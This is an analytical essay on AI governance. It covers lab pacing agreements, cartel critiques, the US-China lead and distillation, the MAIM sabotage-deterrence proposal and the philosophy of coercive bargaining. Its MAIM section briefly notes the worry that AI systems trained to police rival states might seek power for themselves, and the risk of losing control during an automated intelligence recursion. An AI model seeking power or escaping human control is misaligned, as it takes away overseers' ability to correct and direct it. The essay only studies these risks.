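OpenAI says that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its own pause in September hurt its competitive position. To help with this lack of information, it has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next word in a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits the figures are hard to compare between labs, and that outsiders can't verify them because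 they come from OpenAI's internal code.

Embedded evaluators are more promising and have already produced some information. METR reached its estimate of Anthropic's speed after reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. But rivals will want to know whether the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the same article points out that one of its funders was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic.

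When companies slow down on condition that rivals do, an evaluator's reports also have to reach those rivals. If METR found that Anthropic had secretly sped up but could tell only Anthropic, OpenAI still wouldn't know. Companies might accept wider reporting if evaluators disclosed only whether a company had kept to the agreed pace, and not the company's methods.

### Does an agreed slowdown protect the leaders?

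Economists use much the same theory to explain how companies fix prices without a contract. Each company keeps its price high because the others would answer a cut with a price war. An agreement between AI developers to slow down could also break competition law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from that law a ruse.

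Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Amodei is trying to raise his rivals' costs. It says Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else, which turns the burden into an advantage. The American Conservative adds that only large, established companies could easily afford to comply, and that new companies and open-source developers would suffer most.

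Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. A leader gains if everyone stops where they are, but in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy the leader waits while the follower catches up, giving up its lead in return for safety.

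Their model doesn't show whether real companies would slow down for the sake of profit. Its companies have no reason to slow down except danger, because without the hazard they would earn more by racing together. But the model assumes that development costs nothing, while Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor quoted by UA.News, thinks a slowdown would suit the labs because each more powerful AI model costs much more than the last. The head of the chip maker Nvidia, which earns money when others build faster, opposes a slowdown.

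The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the AI industry is capturing its regulators. In a passage quoted by UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI in public and mostly distrust the industry. That is a reason to expect closer scrutiny of the rules, but the companies may still influence them.

Amodei wants the rules to cover only developers at or near the frontier, but UA.News notes that he leaves regulators to set the threshold. A high threshold would exempt most small companies until they could challenge the leaders. Exempting them after that would defeat the rules' purpose, because a newcomer that raced past the others would expose everyone to the hazard. Some protection for incumbents is therefore hard to avoid. A law written and enforced by people outside the industry would at least prevent the leaders from setting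 the threshold, and is a better answer to Karpf's objection than a private agreement.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

In the simplest version of the model, China would soon catch up if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies kept racing. With the numbers above, a follower seven months behind would move twice as fast as the leader and catch up in about 14 months. But the model assumes that a follower's top speed doesn't depend on what the leader does.

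ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. The estimate relies partly on a calculation by the think tank IFP. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about six and a half months of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following is somewhat larger, because followers can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, copy published techniques and steal secrets.

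The effect of a slowdown would then depend on how American companies went about it. If they kept developing at full speed but released each model six months later, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer for models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap, or even widen it. If the United States instead limited computing power or the use of AI in AI research, it would probably lose some but not all of its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

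Delayed release isn't pacing, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. It also lengthens the lag before others can see what a developer has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag makes a pacing agreement harder to sustain, so a delayed-release policy that protects the American lead could make Chinese restraint less likely.

The estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk admits that evidence on distillation is scarce, and American labs are trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences held, Chinese labs would fall further behind, but they would also depend less on new American models, so a slowdown by American labs would slow them less.

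The time needed for safety work also matters. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Anthropic estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the work takes as long as Lifland expects, the United States would lose its lead long before finishing, even if Chinese developers slowed down somewhat, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

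Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race whatever happened, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This is a conditional strategy like the grim trigger, but the United States would hold back while China was still free to race, so it could lose part of its lead before anyone knew whether China would respond. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

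There is little sign so far that Beijing would join in. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The article isn't a formal government position, but China has reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants to combine coordination on safety with continued export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips and help preserve the American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a follower never slows down until it has caught up. An agreement for China to slow down while it was behind would therefore need some other inducement, such as a share of the benefits or a credible promise that the United States wouldn't exploit its lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticises Amodei for not explaining how China would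 react to an overwhelming American advantage.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying each other's conduct. These measures wouldn't commit either country to slowing down, but they would start work on verification, which takes time to develop. Even with good verification, the threat to resume racing might be too weak to keep two states at a slower pace, and some proposals would add a threat to sabotage the rival's data centres.

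## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that expects to win a race has little reason to fear a rival's threat to resume it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a stronger threat, that of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks runs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the training-data company Scale AI at the time. They used the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a deterrence regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

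Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could threaten the survival of the others.
2. Its rivals would see the project coming.
3. They could stop it.
4. They would rather stop it, and risk retaliation, than let it succeed.
5. Every state knows this, so none makes the attempt.

The sabotage could range from secret interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. (The payoffs and probabilities in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

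### Description or proposal?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers. Yet the Center for AI Safety tells policymakers that they "must put this strategy into action". In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), the think-tank analysts Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting what states would do or recommending it.

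In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published in September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) separated their prediction from their proposal more clearly than the original paper had. They predict that states will want to sabotage a rival that comes close to superintelligence, whether or not anyone recommends it. They propose ways to make such sabotage less haphazard. States would tell each other which projects they won't tolerate, and agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that starts small and secret and becomes more open and destructive. They would also allow inspections and avoid fortifying their AI projects against attack. The original paper also recommended building data centres far from where people live.

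The prediction is about the future, since so far governments have mostly limited themselves to export controls. In *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives only his own views, David Abecassis asks why they have not done more. One possible answer is that few leaders yet believe that superintelligence is near or would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this matters for deterrence too, because a government will hold back only if it thinks its rivals take the danger seriously enough to attack. The main parties therefore have to believe in MAIM before it can work.

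### How dangerous a rival's success would be

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with the only superhuman AI scientists and engineers could invent and build new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. They add that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. This is another example of the commitment problem, and sabotage is a less drastic response to it than a full preventive war.

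Wildeford and Delaney question whether a lead would be large enough, or safe enough from theft, to be decisive. They also think nuclear powers could protect their weapons against AI-assisted attacks. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

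Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a small lead could grow quickly in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even such a recursion would bring dominance, because a country that let AI develop so quickly might lose control of it. But a system that nobody controlled would also endanger other countries, including allies, so rivals would still have a reason to stop the project.

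The possibility of theft weakens the case for sabotage more, because theft lets a rival keep up. One reader, defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. But theft doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of the system, and may increase it by putting the same system in two places.

### What rivals can see

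A state that wants to stop dangerous AI projects has to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American rivals.

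Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and that the work is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites. Each side may put out false information about its progress. A spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal some of its methods too, so the target may treat monitoring as an attempt to get ahead.

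A state might miss a rival's bid for dominance, or it might mistake a harmless project, such as stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, for one. Suppose that one project in ten is a bid for dominance, and that monitoring flags 80 per cent of those bids and 10 per cent of the other projects. Out of 100 projects, it would flag 8 of the 10 bids and 9 of the 90 harmless projects. Nine of the 17 alarms, or 53 per cent, would be false, and two bids would go unnoticed.

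The share of false alarms is high because harmless projects far outnumber bids for dominance. If monitoring flagged only 2 per cent of harmless projects, about 18 per cent of alarms would be false. If it still flagged 10 per cent of them, but only one project in a hundred was a bid for dominance, about 93 per cent of alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to mistaken attacks, but say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They also think large projects are hard to hide. The data centres give off so much heat that it would be difficult to put them underground, and security at most laboratories is lax. Inspections and checks on where chips are could make projects even harder to hide.

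A state that has publicly promised to act on its alarms will find it harder to ignore a doubtful one, although rivals would be afraid and badly informed even without MAIM. The inspections also raise a problem that Abecassis calls circular. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, yet without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks the state would have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that pose no danger or targets unrelated to AI. Governments would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

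### Where to draw the line

Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence. The target must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing some line, and the other side must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The other side must be visibly able and visibly willing to respond. The harm from the response must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target must take such harm into account. He thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions, and that its biggest weakness is the line itself.

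Hendrycks's example of a line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a project to take months, which would give rivals time to notice it and respond. Abecassis thinks it might move too quickly for that, and that a line so close to superintelligence leaves almost no room for error.

A developer can also easily approach full automation gradually, automating a little more of its research each month and never taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing". Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of an intelligence explosion had arguably begun, given how much AI engineering coding agents already did. A government that meant to act at full automation would have had to decide how much more automation to allow.

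Moving the line back to an earlier capability is also difficult. A model that becomes better at programming in general also becomes better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can make a model more capable after training it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive, but nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. A line at "AGI" would be too vague, but governments could start with a rough one and make it more precise through regular talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn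 from a minor act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

The power grid is weak evidence for deterrence, since other countries may not have wanted to attack it anyway. A country also has to do something unusual to attack a power grid, and it loses nothing by staying well away from the line. AI developers, by contrast, move towards the line in their ordinary work, and one that stops early to be safe may lose customers to a rival that goes a little further.

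Abecassis would rather draw lines much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which governments could monitor more easily. But these lines would delay many harmless uses of AI, and governments would have to accept limits long before the danger was obvious.

### Stopping a project or slowing it

Frontier AI depends on hardware worth billions of dollars and on fragile supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja say a powerful state could block these supply chains for months or years. Much of the hardware comes from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war, so interfering with that supply could be as dangerous as attacking a data centre.

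Other kinds of sabotage may do less lasting harm. Developers watch training closely and keep earlier versions of their models, so they can often restore one from before the interference. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the famous computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. He has also taken part in exercises in which players act out a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them down, but he hadn't seen it stop one. He admits this is a small sample.

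Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Sabotage can damage large data centres, but it can't easily prevent researchers elsewhere from finding better algorithms or designing better chips. As these improvements build up and developers learn to train a model across many sites, they will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without large data centres. Deterrence would therefore slow progress for a while but probably not halt it.

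A delay could still be valuable, because it would give researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to prepare. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can agree on arrangements that each can verify.

Those years could also make the threat more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at major projects to improve, partly because AI systems will help to find and fix weaknesses. If secret sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a government would have only missiles left, and it might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report. The two philosophers also worry that states would train AI systems to police rivals and gain power over them, which could make the systems more likely to seek power for themselves. But states might train such systems anyway, and the extra time would help safety research, so the philosophers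 can't say which effect is larger.

### Whether sabotage is worth the risk

Suppose a state's expected loss from a rival's success is 30, for example because it sees a 30 per cent chance of losing 100. If it tries to sabotage the project, it will lose 12 to the rival's retaliation whether or not the attempt works. An attempt that succeeds with probability p reduces the expected loss from the rival's success by 30p, so sabotage is worthwhile only if 30p is more than 12, which means p must be above 40 per cent.

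| Change to the example | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The rival works out who did it only half the time | 20% |
| Sabotage merely delays the project, which saves 15 instead of 30 | 80% |
| The state acts on every alarm, and 53% of alarms are false | 85% |
| Sabotage also brings a 5% chance of a war that would cost 400 | Not worthwhile even if certain to succeed |

Secrecy makes sabotage more attractive, but the problems of delay and false alarms that critics raise make it much less attractive. A small chance of a terrible war can rule it out. Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative.

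A state that wanted to keep developing superintelligence could exploit this by promising massive retaliation against saboteurs. In the example, it would only have to raise the expected loss from retaliation above 30. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Baum and colleagues suggested something similar in 2022. They thought that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could allow rival AI powers to coexist fairly peacefully. The state developing the AI may also have more to lose than the saboteur.

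Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But Rendall and colleagues think attitudes could change if a rival's systems were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

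Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change too, since MAD would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. They say that intelligence services already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The Iranian case shows that states sometimes attack a project before it is finished, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is little evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other.

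### Whether the threat deters

A state may fail to deter its rival even if it is certain to carry out a threat of sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the paper appeared. A state that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

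Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that the threat would cover only especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so a country could continue the rest of its AI work. Suppose this safer work is worth 20 to a developer, a successful bid for dominance is worth 50, and a sabotaged bid leaves it with nothing. If sabotage stops a bid with probability q, the bid is worth 50 × (1 − q) on average, so the developer prefers the safer work once q is above 60 per cent. If it had to give up the safer work as well, holding back would be worth nothing and the bid would always be at least as good.

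In the simplest version of the earlier example, sabotage was worthwhile above 40 per cent. Between 40 and 60 per cent, therefore, one side does better to sabotage and the other to carry on anyway. The result is repeated sabotage with no restraint, much like the exercises Abecassis describes.

Monitoring errors raise the requirement further. If monitoring catches only 80 per cent of bids, sabotage has to work more than 75 per cent of the time when a state attempts it. The false alarms raise this figure to about 79 per cent, because a developer that holds back may suffer sabotage anyway and so gains less from restraint.

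Where sabotage isn't reliable enough, a state can threaten additional harm. If q is 50 per cent, the bid is worth 25 and the safer work 20, so the threat of a further expected loss of more than 5 would be enough to deter the bid. Abecassis thinks MAIM would come to rely on such punishment, since delay alone is unlikely to discourage a government that hopes for lasting dominance or fears permanent defeat. Relying on it would make escalation more likely. He allows that leaders who dislike risk might hold back even when the average result favours a bid, though fear of a rival could push them to go ahead.

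If the threat deterred most bids for dominance, governments would have less reason to carry it out. If only one project in a hundred was such a bid, 93 per cent of alarms would be false, and sabotage in response to an alarm would prevent an average loss of about 2 but cause a loss of 12. A sensible government would stop responding. Rivals would eventually notice, and some might try for dominance again. The solution is better monitoring, so the inspections matter more to MAIM than its name suggests.

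Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But a state might fortify a data centre because it feared an unjustified attack. A government that wanted to negotiate might also find it hard to do so under threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that American voters could see an agreement with China on these terms as giving in to blackmail.

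### Compared with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with MAD was meant as a teaching aid, and that critics are wrong to test MAIM against the conditions for nuclear deterrence. Comparing the two is still useful, because some of the differences favour MAIM.

| | Nuclear deterrence under MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state punishes | A nuclear attack | An attempt to gain AI dominance |
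| When it acts | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether it can still respond after the other side moves first | Yes, if enough of its weapons survive | Probably not, once the other side has a decisive advantage |
| How clear the line is | Very clear | Unclear, because progress is gradual |
| How reliable the response is | Almost certain to do terrible damage | Uncertain, and the target may recover |

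Under MAD, each superpower could own nuclear weapons as long as it didn't use them, whereas MAIM would prevent a state from completing the AI technology. In that respect, MAIM is closer to the effort to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons, which treats building a bomb as a violation in itself.

MAIM's threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation because sabotage comes before the harm and can still prevent it. Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country, its leaders may see no point in retaliating, since that can't bring the country back. If sabotage is likely enough to work, a state would do it out of self-interest, and saying so beforehand is closer to a warning than a threat.

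In the Cold War, a state could wait before responding because its submarines and protected missiles would survive an attack. Tan argues that no such second strike is possible once a rival has won the AGI race. A state that waited for proof might be unable to respond.

Arnold thinks this could lead each side to attack first, for fear that the other is about to. The danger is real if AI systems carry out the attacks. Otherwise the pressure to attack first is weaker than between two nuclear powers with vulnerable weapons, because damaging a rival's data centre doesn't generally stop the rival from damaging yours.

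Another dispute is over attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney see the difficulty of attribution as a weakness of MAIM, since a nuclear power has to know whom to strike back at. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who will do it. They are right, but they also want minor sabotage to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line, and a developer can't learn much from a failure that it takes for an accident or blames on someone else.

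Both forms of deterrence require rivals to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, partly so that neither side could hope to survive a nuclear war. MAIM likewise depends on states not shielding their AI projects from each other. Compliance with the treaty was easier to check, however. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a later treaty distinguished two identical-looking Soviet missiles by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No equivalent test shows what an AI system can do. Private companies also own most of the projects, and may not want to leave them exposed to preserve a balance between governments.

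### Resilience instead of sabotage

Some later proposals try to make sabotage unnecessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to deter conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its progress. The strategy is modeled on the changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who like Mueller contributed to the RAND critique, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

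Resilience could mean that a country can withstand a rival's lead. If the rival's success were then expected to do the country 10 units of harm instead of 30, sabotage would no longer be worth a retaliation that did 12, because even fully effective sabotage would prevent only 10. The rival would also have less to gain from succeeding.

It could also mean that a country's own AI projects can withstand an attack, which has a less certain effect. Nuclear missiles that could survive a first strike made the Cold War safer, because neither side had to use them quickly or lose them. But an AI project that could survive sabotage might give its owner a decisive advantage, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy fortification as a step towards war. Whether fortification calms or frightens a rival depends on whether the rival thinks it can tolerate what the project will produce.

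## When a bargain is coercive, and what is wrong with that

A country that thinks its rival blackmailed it into an agreement to slow AI development has less reason to keep it. Yet few people would call it blackmail when a chip maker withholds chips until its customer pays, although the customer also faces an unwelcome consequence for refusing. Philosophers disagree about what makes one proposal coercive and the other not.

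Modern work on the question starts with Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his conditions. A coerces B if A wants B not to do something and tells B that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it. B must believe this and hold back, partly to avoid the consequence. The conditions also cover threats that make someone act. If B ignores the threat, A has only attempted coercion. Some philosophers reject this last point, since whether B gives in may depend on nothing more than B's mood that day. (The figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

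### How the baseline decides

These conditions don't separate threats from ordinary offers. A travel agent who provides holidays only to customers who pay also makes not paying less attractive than paying. Nozick therefore compared each proposal with a baseline situation. A threat would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not.

A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than what people can normally expect, and otherwise it is an offer. For a robber's victim, the less-liked outcome is keeping her money and getting hurt. People can normally keep their money without getting hurt, so the robber has made a threat. For a travel agent's customer, it is going without a holiday. People don't normally get free holidays, so the agent has made an offer.

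Nozick called the baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what is likely to happen or what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. In another example, a drug dealer will sell an addict his usual dose only if the addict also does something disagreeable. The addict expected to get the drug on the usual terms, though the dealer had no duty to supply it. Nozick thought both proposals were threats, and suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ.

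Harry Frankfurt objected to using people's expectations to tell threats from offers. If a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a poorer offer. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that Frankfurt instead asked what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. He added that withholding a benefit can also be a threat, if the recipient can't get something essential elsewhere and the proposer demands an unfair price for it.

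Alan Wertheimer argues in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they have a right to be, and if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, illustrates the importance of rights with two pharmacists. Each refuses to hand over an urgently needed medicine unless the patient pays $50. One runs a private shop, where $50 is a reasonable price, while the other has a public job that requires her to supply the medicine free. Both patients face the same choice, but only the public pharmacist's patient could demand the money back on the grounds that she had coerced him.

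Wertheimer accepted that other baselines are useful for other purposes. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another teaching handout, describes a man who will rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. This is an offer compared with what the swimmer can expect, since he would otherwise drown. It is also a threat if the man has a duty to rescue him for free, so people who disagree about whether he has that duty will disagree about whether he is making a threat.

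Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, thought this approach missed why people object to coercion, which is that it takes away freedom. If they had to settle everyone's rights before calling a proposal coercive, they would already have answered the question that the word was supposed to help with. Zimmerman kept the expected course of events as his baseline, so he accepted that the slave owner makes an offer. But he argued that an offer is coercive if the proposer is actively keeping the recipient out of some other feasible situation that the recipient would strongly prefer.

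In Zimmerman's example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker and abandons him on an island. The next day he offers the worker a bad job as the only alternative to starving. Another factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thought both exploit the worker but only the kidnapper coerces him.

### Three proposals to a rival developer

Suppose developer A wants developer B to slow down. A could say that it will keep racing if B refuses, that it will damage B's systems if B refuses, or that it will share its profits if B agrees. The table shows how the baseline affects whether each proposal counts as coercive.

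| If B doesn't slow down | Compared with what B expected | Compared with what A owes B | Compared with a world without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps racing | Offer, if A would have raced anyway | Threat, if A has a duty to slow down | Threat |
| A damages B's systems | Threat, unless A was already doing this | Threat, unless the damage would be justified | Threat |
| A keeps its profits | Offer | Offer, unless A already owes B a share | Offer |

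The proposal to keep racing is the hardest to classify. If B expected A to race in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, B gets 2 by refusing, as it would have without the proposal, and 3 by agreeing, so A has made an offer. But perhaps A should slow down whatever B does, because A's hurried work could kill people who never agreed to the risk. A would then be demanding something in return for what it ought to do anyway, like the slave owner.

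Without A, B could race alone and get 4, which is more than it gets from either answer to A's proposal. The result of Frankfurt's test therefore depends on whether we imagine a world without A's whole project or one without only its proposal. The second seems more sensible, since a company doesn't threaten its competitors just by existing.

A is also making a threat if it says it will go beyond what it would otherwise have done. In Chicken, for example, B can expect A to give way once B is racing, so A threatens B if it says it will race anyway.

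A proposal to damage B's systems is a threat by almost any standard. If A had been disrupting B's data centres every month, A could call a promise to stop an offer, which is a good reason not to define threats by expectations alone. A more serious argument against calling the proposal coercive is that B may have no right to continue a project that endangers everyone. If so, and if sabotage would be a justified defence, Wertheimer's test implies that A isn't coercing B.

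Kiener's *Coercion* describes a similar disagreement over a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Philosophers who define coercion without reference to rights call this coercive but legitimate. Their definition seems more useful for AI, because governments can agree that a threat of sabotage is coercive while arguing about whether it is justified. Supporters of MAIM would then have to show that the rival's project was dangerous enough to justify coercion, and couldn't avoid the question by calling the threat self-defence.

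B loses nothing by refusing the offer to share profits. But A might earlier have bought up all the chips B needed to compete. In Zimmerman's view, someone who corners the market in penicillin and then sells it to a sick person at an outrageous price is coercing the buyer. If an accident destroyed everyone else's penicillin, the remaining seller could exploit the buyer but wouldn't be coercing him.

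American export controls fall in between. Suppose the United States offered to let China buy more advanced chips if Chinese developers slowed down. When American companies don't sell their own chips, they only withhold a benefit. But the controls also restrict what companies in other countries can sell if they use American technology. To that extent, the United States is actively keeping China from a situation it would prefer, and the offer seems coercive by Zimmerman's test.

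The reason for the controls may matter too. Zimmerman compared two prosecutors who offer a suspect a lighter charge in return for information. He thought the offer was coercive if the prosecutor brought a weak case to frighten the suspect, but not if he brought a charge he could prove and thought of the deal later. By this standard, the chip offer would be more clearly coercive if the United States imposed the controls to have something to trade than if it imposed them for its own security.

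### Can a gain from a threat be fair?

In Nash's model, a party that could inflict a loss of 40 while losing only 10 itself got 65 of the 100 instead of 50. Nash wanted to know what rational bargainers would agree on. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite used similar reasoning to work out what would be fair.

In Braithwaite's example, two neighbours with thin walls are both free to play music at the same hour each evening. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. Each would most like to play alone. If they can't agree, Matthew would rather they both played than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings out of 43 and Luke on the other 17.

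We can see why Matthew, the trumpeter, gets more by applying Nash's rule to simpler numbers. Suppose an evening of playing alone is worth 10 to either man, and an evening of listening to the other is worth 4. If both play at once, Matthew gets 3 and Luke gets 0. If neither plays, Matthew gets 0 and Luke gets 3. Each man's best threat is to play, so they bargain from 3 and 0, and Matthew plays three evenings out of four. If they had to bargain from the payoffs of silence instead, Luke would play three evenings out of four.

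John Rawls rejected Braithwaite's solution in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under that solution, Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, which doesn't seem to give him a better claim to them. Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He thought Braithwaite's method lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

The same problem could arise between AI developers, because the one that worries less about disaster has Matthew's advantage. Suppose two developers, A and B, will both race if talks fail. Racing is worth 2 to A, which ignores the risk, and 0.5 to B, which takes it seriously. If they both hold back, they get 3 each. Nash's rule gives A 3.75 and B 2.25, so B has to pay A 0.75 to get it to hold back. A profits from being reckless, and other developers might learn to appear reckless too.

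In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier wanted to show that morality consists of rules that rational people would accept for their own benefit, but he required them to start from a position they hadn't gained by taking advantage of each other. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes the rule Gauthier used, adapted from John Locke, which forbids making another person worse off except to avoid becoming worse off oneself through dealing with that person. "Worse off" means worse off than one could expect to be if the other person were absent, so failing to help someone doesn't count as making them worse off.

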